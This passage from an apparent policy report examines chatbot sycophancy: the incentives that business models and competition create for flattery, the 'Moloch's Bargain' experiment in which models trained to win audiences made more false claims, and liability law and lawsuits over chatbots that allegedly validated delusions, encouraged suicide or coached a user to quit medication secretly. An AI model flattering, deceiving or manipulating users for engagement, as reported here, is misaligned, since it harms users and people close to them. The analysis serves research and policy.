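If this is right, a developer could remove every reward for agreement from training and still have a reason to flatter. Asking users to check more would not make the AI honest either, because checking every answer equally brings exaggeration back. Competition on headline scores could make the problem worse, because as the advertised accuracy rises, a check that exposes a weak answer does more damage, and the company gains more by avoiding checks. The flattery fades on topics where the AI is about as accurate as advertised.

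Nobody has tested the theory on real companies. It assumes that a company chooses how its AI reports evidence with its reputation in mind, and that users know the policy and draw the right conclusions from it. There is no evidence that any developer does this on purpose, although training that rewards satisfied users might produce the same behaviour by accident. The theory also assumes that checking the AI's answer reveals the truth, so it fits diets better than quarrels. The man might ask a friend for a second opinion only when the chatbot blames him, as the theory requires, but the friend would also hear only his side.

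### Training a model to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated a small market to test how competition affects a model's honesty. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. Another AI played an audience of 20 people, who compared two messages at a time and chose one. Training then made each model more likely to write like the chosen messages. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

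The paper's headline figures are striking. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. However, the sales and election figures combine results from different training runs. Matching each gain with the falsehoods from the same run, for the second version of the training, gives a more mixed picture:

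| Task and model | Gain in win rate over the untrained model, in percentage points | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

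False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. These claims remained fairly rare throughout, and on social media Llama won more often while making fewer of them. A model may evidently learn to deceive when it learns to please an audience, but it can also win in other ways.

El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. So the improved appeal was not limited to the simulation. The test did not measure whether false claims caused the preference.

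The simulated customers saw the pitches but never the product, so a lie could not lose a sale. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. A real buyer would notice when the case arrived, and might return it or leave a bad review. Competition punishes that kind of lie reasonably well, but it is much worse at punishing bad advice about a quarrel, which the user may never recognise as bad.

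This experiment also exposes a weakness in the evidence that users don't want more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic by adding a line of instructions, and its flattery may have been clumsy. Training a model on millions of user choices can reinforce the kinds of agreement people like and remove the kinds that annoy them.

### Subscriptions, advertising and other ways to get paid

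A developer's reason to flatter also depends on who pays it and for what.

| Source of income | What brings in more money | When flattery could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Flat monthly subscription | Sign-ups and renewals | When it makes users reluctant to cancel |
| Advertising | More conversations in which to show ads | When it brings users back or keeps them talking |
| Companion app | Attachment to an artificial friend or partner | Nearly always, since users pay to feel understood |
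| Software for a company's own staff | Work that holds up | Rarely, because the employer pays for mistakes |
| Chatbot that serves a company's customers | Sales and fewer complaints | When it persuades those customers to buy |

Under a flat subscription, the developer pays for the computing power used in an extra hour of conversation and earns nothing from it, so its incentive is to get the user to renew. With advertising, the extra hour can bring in enough revenue to cover that expense, so the developer can earn more from a man who comes back every evening to complain about his partner.

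Advertising in chatbots is new and growing fast. OpenAI set out its rules for ads in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* in January 2026 and introduced ads the following month. They appear below answers for adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs 8 dollars a month in the United States. More expensive plans have no ads. Free users can refuse ads if they accept fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads had reached 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives a figure of 83 countries, and 20,000 advertisers in late August.

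Other companies have taken different positions:

- Google has tested ads in AI Mode, the chatbot version of its search engine. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, found that it is now hiring an engineering director to develop ads for its Gemini chatbot, which would draw on several messages in a conversation. After reporters asked about the listing, Google replaced "ads" in the job title with "monetisation" and declined to comment on its plans, according to a Serbian report, *Gugl planira uvođenje reklama u aplikaciju Gemini na osnovu istorije četovanja* (2026).
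- Anthropic says that Claude will stay free of ads, as *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private* notes.
- Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the ads and posts they see on its social networks. A conversation there can earn money even if no ad appears in it.

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and says it does not optimise for time spent. It also keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics, but its list does not mention relationships. These promises address advertisers' influence over what ChatGPT recommends, but they do less about flattery, because an answer that no advertiser has influenced can still tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI also tracks return visits, and each one is another chance to show an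 ad. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* proposes independent audits and a strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that shape the model's behaviour.

For now, though, the incentive from advertising looks modest. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of 1 billion dollars by the end of August. Spread over more than a billion weekly users, that is less than a dollar per user per year, while a Go subscriber in the United States pays 96 dollars a year. Persuading one free user to subscribe therefore brings in about as much as showing ads to a hundred average users for a year.

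Ads did not create the problem either. The flattering GPT-4o update came out ten months before ChatGPT carried ads, and all the models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested, including Anthropic's, tended to favor the user. No study has yet compared how sycophantic chatbots are under different business models, so it is unclear whether banning ads would reduce flattery.

Companion apps have the clearest incentive to flatter users, whether they charge a subscription or show ads. A person who pays for an artificial friend is likely to cancel if it keeps taking other people's side. Some customers are isolated, and agreement may be what most attracts them to the app and also what poses the greatest risk to them.

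Business customers have more reason to want candour. An employer who buys a coding assistant pays for the bugs, can test rival products before signing a contract, and doesn't feel flattered when the assistant praises an employee's bad idea. But a shop that puts a chatbot on its website wants it to sell products. The chatbot's developer can satisfy the shop even when a shopper ends up with the wrong item, because the shopper has no say in which chatbot the shop buys.

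## How liability rules could make developers pay for harm

A developer that loses no customers over bad advice may still improve the advice if it expects to pay damages. When the company chooses between two designs, what counts is the expected payment, which is the harm $h$ multiplied by the chance $q$ that the developer will have to pay for it:

$$\text{expected payment} = q \times h$$

### The chance of having to pay

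In the invented example, the candid chatbot did $1 of harm per user per year and the agreeable one did $5. Suppose developers pay for only one harm in four, because most people never sue or can't prove their case.

| Dollars per user and year (invented) | Candid | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 10 | 12 |
| Expected damages | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Developer's result | 9.75 | 10.75 |
| Expected damages if courts award four times the harm | 1 | 5 |
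| Developer's result with the higher awards | 9 | 7 |

With ordinary damages, the developer still picks the agreeable version. If courts award four times the harm in the cases that succeed, the developer expects to pay for all the harm and picks the candid version. *Deterrence and Damages*, a law review article, calls this rule the "multiplier principle". Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award more than the harm only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Without that chance, a larger award would make the developer pay more than the harm it caused.

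Shavell (2005) argues in *Liability for Accidents* that a firm that dumps toxic waste at night should pay extra because it often isn't caught, while a firm that does harm in plain sight should not. A developer whose chatbot takes the man's side in the quarrel with his partner resembles the firm that dumps at night, even if the developer hides nothing, because the partner doesn't know the conversation took place.

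The multiplier becomes unwieldy when payment is very unlikely. If a longer quarrel costs 50 dollars, as estimated earlier, and only one in 10,000 leads to payment, the successful partner would have to receive 500,000 dollars. American courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and the Supreme Court has indicated that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Calandrillo (2012) argues that requiring bad conduct has no economic justification when a defendant has escaped liability before. He also warns that enormous awards for merely offensive behaviour can deter too much and raise prices.

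### Carelessness or harm alone

Suppose courts treat the candid version as reasonable care and every harm leads to payment. Under negligence, which requires proof of carelessness, the developer keeps 10 dollars with the candid version and 7 with the agreeable one. Under strict liability, which requires no such proof, it keeps 9 and 7. The developer chooses the candid version under either rule. Shavell proves that the two rules lead to the same care in general, as long as courts set the right standard and damages equal the harm.

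Negligence can work even when too few people sue for strict liability to work. It makes the candid version more profitable once the chance of payment exceeds 40%, compared with 50% under strict liability, because a developer that meets the standard isn't liable.

But escaping liability also means the developer doesn't pay for the dollar of harm that the candid version still causes. Suppose a new group of users would bring in 60 cents each and add a dollar of harm each. Under negligence, the developer would gain by serving them. Under strict liability, it would lose 40 cents on each user and so would not serve them.

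Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply, because they have to establish only the harm and its cause. To judge negligence, they must also work out which precautions were worthwhile and which the company took. Shavell points out that courts can't demand care they can't observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. Similarly, a court might not be able to observe how much weight an AI company gives thumbs-up ratings in training.

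Weil adds in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts examine care narrowly. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have trained on users' approval at all. OpenAI would therefore have been easier to fault before it added a sycophancy test than after.

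A plaintiff could also bring a product liability claim for a *defective design*, which typically requires showing that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. For a chatbot, the alternative might be another candidate model that the company trained and rejected, and the company's internal test results could show how the two differed. The developer could reply that the alternative was a worse product because users preferred the released version in an A/B test.

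If the man's partner sued, she would have to prove different things under each rule:

| Rule | What she must prove, besides her harm and its cause | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed her a duty of care and took less care than a reasonable company would | Tests for sycophancy are new, and passing one may look careful enough |
| Defective design | The chatbot is a product, and a reasonable alternative would have been safer | Agreement is often the right answer, so the defect lies in a tendency |
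| Strict liability | Nothing about the developer's care | American courts mostly reserve it for unusually dangerous activities and some product defects |

Even if she no longer had to prove carelessness, she would still have to show that the answer changed what the man did and that the law compensates the kind of loss she suffered. A friend who wrongly told the man he was right would not normally be liable to her.

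### Weil's proposal for catastrophes

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes a liability system for much larger harms. It starts from the problem that most of the expected harm from advanced AI may come from disasters too large for anyone to pay for. A company that would go bankrupt anyway has no financial reason to avoid making a disaster even worse.

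Gabriel Weil would apply strict liability to the training and release of advanced AI systems, as the law already does to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, he considers a model that one company trains, a second adapts and a third sells. If all three activities counted as abnormally dangerous, a person injured by the model could sue all three companies.

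Weil would also let courts charge for disasters that did not happen. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and tricks or pressures people into taking part. The drug injures 100 of them, at a cost of 100,000 dollars each. The jury also finds that releasing this system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing 1 trillion dollars. The expected cost of that risk is

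$$0.002 \times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 2{,}000{,}000{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

Each of the 100 people would therefore receive 20 million dollars in punitive damages on top of the 100,000 dollars for the injury. These awards make the developer pay for the whole risk only if releasing such a system always leads to a smaller accident and a successful lawsuit. If that happened only half the time, the punitive damages would have to double, by the same logic as the multiplier.

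The method depends on small accidents, which Weil calls warning shots, being far more common than catastrophes. He calculates that with 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times as large as the most a company could insure against. In the interview, he put the largest insurance policies at around $10 billion, so damages could cover a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. With only ten warning shots per catastrophe, they could cover $100 billion.

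Juries would have to estimate these risks from the testimony of opposing experts. Weil accepts that they will make mistakes, but companies would still expect to pay roughly the right amount as long as the estimates weren't consistently too high or too low. He also wants developers to carry more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough capital of its own could not release the model.

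### From catastrophes to quarrels

The economic case for strict liability also applies to everyday advice, since courts can't observe much of a developer's care there either. But the law calls an activity abnormally dangerous when it is uncommon and creates large risks even when done carefully, and a chatbot that more than a billion people use for help with things like recipes and quarrels is hard to fit into that category. A legislature would probably have to write a separate rule to make developers strictly liable for such advice.

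Punitive damages could also make developers pay for harm that never reaches a court, such as a quarrel after which nobody sues. As with catastrophes that a company couldn't pay for, courts would have to award more in the cases that do succeed, and drop the rule that punitive damages require malice or recklessness. For quarrels, though, they would be estimating many small losses that have already happened rather than a 0.2% chance of disaster.

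Weil would increase punitive damages most when preventing the harm that reaches court would also reduce the harm that doesn't. Adding the cost of the quarrels to awards for severe, well-documented harm, such as a suicide after months of conversation, would therefore target the wrong behaviour. A developer that wants to avoid suicide cases will improve how its chatbot recognises and handles a crisis, which could save lives without making the chatbot more candid about an ordinary quarrel.

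Insurance matters less here because a large developer can afford to pay damages for individual quarrels. It is more relevant to the developer of a small companion app whose users are seriously harmed.

Weil's reason for preferring liability to a tax also counts against liability in the case of quarrels. He favours a tax on greenhouse gases because emissions are easy to measure and their damage is hard to trace to any one company. He prefers liability for AI disasters because he expects them to be easier to trace. The harm from agreeable answers is as diffuse as the damage from emissions, but nothing about it is as easy to measure as a tonne of carbon dioxide.

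### Did the answer make a difference?

A developer can argue that the man might have refused to apologise anyway. Suppose that 20 of 100 quarrels drag on after candid answers and 24 of 100 after agreeable ones, which matches the invented four-point difference in the earlier estimate. The agreeable chatbot prolonged four quarrels, but nobody can tell which four. For any one of the 24 couples, the chance that the agreeable answer prolonged the quarrel is 4 in 24, or one in six.

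Courts normally require a chance above 50% that the defendant caused the harm, so all 24 partners would lose, and the developer would have no reason to change anything. Shavell describes an alternative called *proportional liability*, under which the developer pays each partner one sixth of the harm. With 50 dollars of harm per quarrel, it pays 24 × 50 / 6, or 200 dollars, which equals the harm from the four quarrels it prolonged. Courts have sometimes divided damages in a similar way, according to market share, when several companies sold a harmful product and nobody could tell whose had caused an injury.

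This would work only if the court knew the real difference, but a developer that measured it would be producing evidence against itself.

The developer may be liable even though the man made his own choice, because a later choice often does not excuse a defendant who could have foreseen it, and a developer can foresee that people will often follow its chatbot's advice. A court could still reduce what the man recovers if he was careless. Shavell shows that this gives victims a reason to take care too. For the man, that could mean asking someone else before acting on the advice, but his partner had no such precaution available.

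### Losses nobody sues over

Few people would hire a lawyer to recover 50 dollars. Class actions can combine many small claims, and a state attorney general can sue on behalf of residents who would never sue on their own.

Courts could also avoid costly arguments about how much each couple suffered. Shavell shows that a developer has the same incentive whether it pays each victim's exact loss or pays every victim the average loss, so a court could take the amount from a table. The court would still have to find out which couples the chatbot had affected. Shavell expects even class actions to cost more than other ways of controlling pollution that continuously harms millions of people.

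Some losses have no legal remedy. Courts do not normally compensate people for a relationship that has grown colder. People could once sue an outsider for turning their spouse against them, but most American states have abolished such claims. Weil acknowledges a similar limit for election interference and misinformation, which harm the public without giving any one person a right to sue. Suing over subtler effects, such as a general decline in people's willingness to compromise, would be even harder.

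Shavell suggests that the state collect a fine on top of damages when money can't replace what the victim lost. The developer then has a reason to prevent the whole loss, while the victim receives only what money can usefully replace. Someone would still have to estimate the harm to set the fine.

### Advice as speech

American law strongly protects the expression of opinions. In 1991, a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had fallen seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. It held that product liability covers physical objects, not the ideas in a book. A developer could argue that product liability should not cover a chatbot's advice either.

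Plaintiffs can answer that they are suing over the chatbot's design, not an opinion. A book gives every reader the same text, whereas a developer may have trained its chatbot to adapt its answers to what each user likes. Plaintiffs who claim that the company added thumbs-up ratings to the training without testing for flattery are challenging a decision its engineers made.

This reply works better for some harms than for others. A jury can decide whether a chatbot lied about a booking without judging any opinion. But to find that it was too sympathetic about the quarrel, the jury would have to decide what a good friend should have said. Judges have started to consider the speech defence in lawsuits against chatbot companies, mostly in cases of much more serious harm.

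### Useful products and hidden incidents

Liability can also discourage products that do more good than harm. Weil replies that strict liability should discourage only products whose risks exceed their benefits. That is true if the developer earns as much as the product is worth, but a free chatbot may be worth far more to its users than the company earns from it. If even a candid chatbot did a dollar of harm per user each year, that would be more than OpenAI's ads bring in per user. A developer that paid for all of that harm would then lose money on people it could serve only with ads, although many of them might value the chatbot at 20 dollars.

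Weil would rather subsidise a service's benefits than excuse its developer from paying for harm. Without such a subsidy, a negligence rule is easier on free services, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the harm that remains. But Shavell shows that companies tend to take too much care when the standard is unclear and they can't predict how a court will judge them. A developer might then make its chatbot refuse to discuss relationships, or always defend the absent partner, even when that partner is abusive.

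A developer can also lower its expected payment by reducing the number of successful lawsuits. Suppose courts award four times the harm because one case in four succeeds. If the developer keeps fewer records or settles the worst cases quietly, so that only one case in eight succeeds, its expected payment falls by half while the harm stays the same. Courts could raise the multiplier to eight, but only if they noticed the change.

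Weil recognises a related danger in catastrophic AI risk, where the cheapest way to prevent small accidents may do little to prevent large ones. Tying punitive damages to measures that reduce both kinds of accident would help, but to do this for chatbots, courts would need to know how the measures affect ordinary conversations. A company that hides its worst conversations could also hide that information.

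### Lawsuits and regulation

Economists have long compared lawsuits with rules that a regulator sets in advance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations, which point in different directions for everyday chatbot advice:

| Question | Liability has the advantage when | Everyday chatbot advice |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | Companies know more than regulators | Favours liability, because developers have the conversations and the test results |
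| Can the company pay? | Its assets cover the harm | Favours liability for large developers, less so for small apps |
| Will victims sue? | Most of them will | Favours regulation, because many don't know they were harmed |
| What does enforcement cost? | Harm is rare, so courts are seldom busy | Favours regulation, because the harms are small and frequent |

In his later survey, Shavell compares people who don't know they are being harmed to people who breathe in an odourless carcinogen. Regulators can test the air, and in principle they could test a chatbot by asking it about thousands of quarrels. This would measure how often the chatbot agrees when it should not, but not how those answers affect people's lives.

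Weil argues that regulators know too little about advanced AI to write good rules, while strict liability gives developers a reason to look for safety measures nobody has thought of yet. This is an advantage in dealing with sycophancy, since attempts to remove it from reward models have had uneven results. He was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Their case is stronger for everyday quarrels, because a developer that almost never faces a lawsuit has little reason to look for new safety measures.

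*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators misjudge risks and some injurers escape lawsuits or can't pay. For example, a regulator could require every developer to test for sycophancy, while courts dealt with severe harm that the tests missed. Weil accepts such rules if the law states that following them does not protect a company from being sued.

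### Bills in the United States

The AI LEAD Act is the American proposal that best fits a harmful chatbot answer. It would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Josh Hawley's office. Individuals and state attorneys general could sue in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty and strict liability, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains. Plaintiffs could base a design claim on a reasonable alternative design, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. That would help a user who could show that a more candid version was available, but the partner would still have to prove causation and a legally recognised loss.

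Newer proposals focus on AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves. Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by their agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley said when he announced the bill that it would cover reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability, while several Republicans stressed the need to keep up with China.

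A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The man's partner is a third party, but a chatbot that only gives him advice may not count as an agent.

A Senate draft from September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies but also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). An earlier House draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a three-year ban on some state laws (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). States could not have required developers to test models before release, but could still have regulated how people use AI (Insurance Journal, 2026). Such a ban could stop a state from requiring a sycophancy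 test, but would probably still allow ordinary negligence claims.

Since January 2026, California law has barred companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. In 2025, a Rhode Island bill proposed strict liability for harm to people other than the user, but only for conduct that would be a tort or a crime if a human did it. The bill would cover an agent that steals money, but probably not a chatbot that tells a user he was right.

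### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

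The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The claimant would still need some evidence that the chatbot's agreement with the user probably contributed to the harm, but might not have to explain how the model produced that agreement.

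The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health, along with some losses of property and data. If a defective chatbot caused the man's partner to develop a diagnosed depression, she could make a claim even though she never used it, but she could not claim for unhappiness alone. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, so a developer could argue that bad advice is just information, while a claimant would blame the software that generated it.

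The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people prove that a company's carelessness had harmed them, but withdrew it in 2025. Negligence claims therefore still depend mainly on each member state's law.

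## What the lawsuits against chatbot companies are testing

The leading lawsuits against chatbot companies concern suicides, delusions, a killing and the safety of children, not ordinary quarrels. But the judges must decide questions that would also come up if the man's partner sued: whether a chatbot is a product, whether its answers are protected speech, and what its developer owes to people who never used it.

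### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had spent months talking to characters on the company's app. In a memorandum included in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers call Garcia's suit the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company. Garcia alleged that Character.AI had made its characters seem human so that children would grow attached to them and keep talking. She sued for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, and also named the company's two founders and Google as defendants.

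Character.AI compared the case to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games. In its court filing, quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company argued that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive such speech and that product liability law "does not apply to a service like C.AI".

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. She also wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the characters' output was speech. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, says the ruling decided that the output is not protected speech because no human intended it. This overstates the ruling, because the judge left that question open.

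The question is still open, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not disclose the terms. A company that settles secretly still pays, but its competitors can't tell how much a similar design might cost them.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, and his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They allege that the chatbot became his closest confidant and gave him information about self-harm when it should have directed him to help. In an amended complaint, they also alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules for conversations about suicide to keep users engaged. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

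OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. It answered in November 2025 that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. A jury could take those messages as proof that the safeguards worked, or conclude that ChatGPT detected the danger each time and continued the conversation.

### Seven suits in one day, and 33 a year later

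On 6 November 2025, two legal groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI. Four concern people who died by suicide: Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. The plaintiffs in the other three, Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin, allege that ChatGPT caused them to develop delusions.

Like the Raines, all seven blame GPT-4o. Their lawyers allege that OpenAI fostered dependence through five features:

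- a memory that stored intimate details
- mannerisms that imitated human empathy
- heightened sycophancy, which mirrored and affirmed users' emotions
- constant encouragement to continue the conversation
- availability at any hour, which could replace human company

In the Shamblin case, the chatbot's last messages allegedly praised the 23-year-old and told him to rest easy, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and point people to real-world support.

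Because the plaintiffs blame five features together, OpenAI might learn little about sycophancy from a verdict in their favour. If a jury awarded 10 million dollars without saying which feature caused the death, the company could limit the chatbot's memory and leave it just as sycophantic. To attribute damages to sycophancy, the jury would need evidence that a more candid model with the same memory and round-the-clock availability would have led to a different outcome.

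In February 2026, a San Francisco judge approved coordinating 12 cases, now known as JCCP 5431. One judge handles the shared evidence and legal questions, though each case can still have its own trial. OpenAI supported the move. The Raines opposed it, probably because theirs was the oldest case and they had the most to lose from a delay. The order paused all 12 cases until a coordinating judge took over.

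The group of suits before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question in these cases was still whether ChatGPT is a product.

In one of the newer suits, Charbel Habib alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor to his 15-year-old son, Mathias, and made dark statements to deepen his engagement. Habib told KQED that the chatbot and Mathias used the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" 32 times over three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). Mathias died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so withdrawing that model has not ended the litigation.

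In another case, the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o wrote a 25-day plan for her to stop her medication and told her to hide it from her doctors. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026), they argue that OpenAI set a hard limit on copyright but let users override its medical guidance. If that is right, it helps them show that a safer design was feasible, because OpenAI had already built a limit that users could not override.

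### If ChatGPT is a service

OpenAI argues in JCCP 5431 that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from product liability law. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* notes that courts have usually seen software this way. The families reply that they are suing over OpenAI's design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

The company could win this argument and still face trial. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that social media platforms were not products for the purpose of strict liability. But she let the young users' negligence claim proceed, and found that neither the First Amendment nor federal immunity for websites blocked it. If Judge Schulman followed her approach, the families would lose their strict liability claims but could still try to prove that OpenAI was negligent.

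That would shift attention from the chatbot to the company, because the families would need to show what OpenAI knew and what a reasonable developer would have done. Warnings from OpenAI's own testers before the April 2025 update could become important evidence. The lawyers behind the November suits expect to question at least 20 OpenAI employees and collect terabytes of records. Even if the families lose, some of those records may become public, and regulators could learn how the company weighed user satisfaction against safety.

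The service argument is also risky for OpenAI, because the law sets standards for service providers too. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in March 2026, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence when it helped someone pursue a case without a lawyer. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* points out that the suit treats OpenAI as a provider of professional services. A court that accepted Nippon's theory might ask why a chatbot should be allowed to tell every user that they have a strong case, since a human lawyer who did that with clients would not stay in practice for long.

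### Victims who never used the chatbot

Nippon did not use ChatGPT in the dispute, so it is suing over an external cost. Two other cases resemble the quarrel more closely, because in both a chatbot allegedly sided with a user against someone in his life.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. In a suit that is part of JCCP 5431, First County Bank, the executor of her estate, alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". The representatives of Soelberg's estate allege in a separate suit that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. OpenAI tried to stop that second suit and failed, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

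The man's partner is in the same position as Adams, because a chatbot confirmed a false belief that someone close to her held about her. But if First County Bank wins, the precedent would probably help people whom a user has physically harmed, and do little for a partner whose only loss is a colder relationship.

In the other case, a woman alleged that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her while it fuelled his delusions about her. In April 2026, a week after she sued, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). She did not have to prove damages first. An order like this can prevent harm instead of compensating for it, but only if the victim knows about the conversations. The woman had found out through the harassment, whereas the man's partner may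 notice only that he is less willing to apologise.

### What the states allege

At least 11 states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026.

| State | Filed in 2026 | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | Deception, unfair practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | 14 October | Unfounded safety claims and misuse of children's data |
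| Texas | October | Misleading safety claims, weak age checks and inadequate parental controls |
| California | November | Deceptive safety claims and public nuisance |

The eight October suits share lawyers and long passages of text, but the states filed them separately. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states present sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and dependency. Their main charge, though, is that the company promised safety it did not deliver. Florida's attorney general also wants Altman to pay personally, alleging that he pushed through the release of GPT-4o without enough safety review.

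OpenAI answered the eight suits by pointing to its protections for young users. It also defended its safeguards in response to the Texas suit, which seeks to keep minors off ChatGPT, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* (2026).

### Deception, unfairness and nuisance

A family that sues over a death must prove that the chatbot caused it, but a state that sues for deception does not have to trace an injury to a particular conversation. Under Florida law, the state must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to that consumer's detriment. This avoids the problem of the 24 prolonged quarrels, where nobody could tell which four the chatbot had caused.

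But a penalty for deception depends on what the company said about its product, not directly on the harm. Florida can ask for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 people who saw a misleading advertisement, the penalty could reach $1 billion, however many of them the chatbot had harmed. OpenAI could avoid future penalties by dropping the promise and adding a warning, without changing how the chatbot answers.

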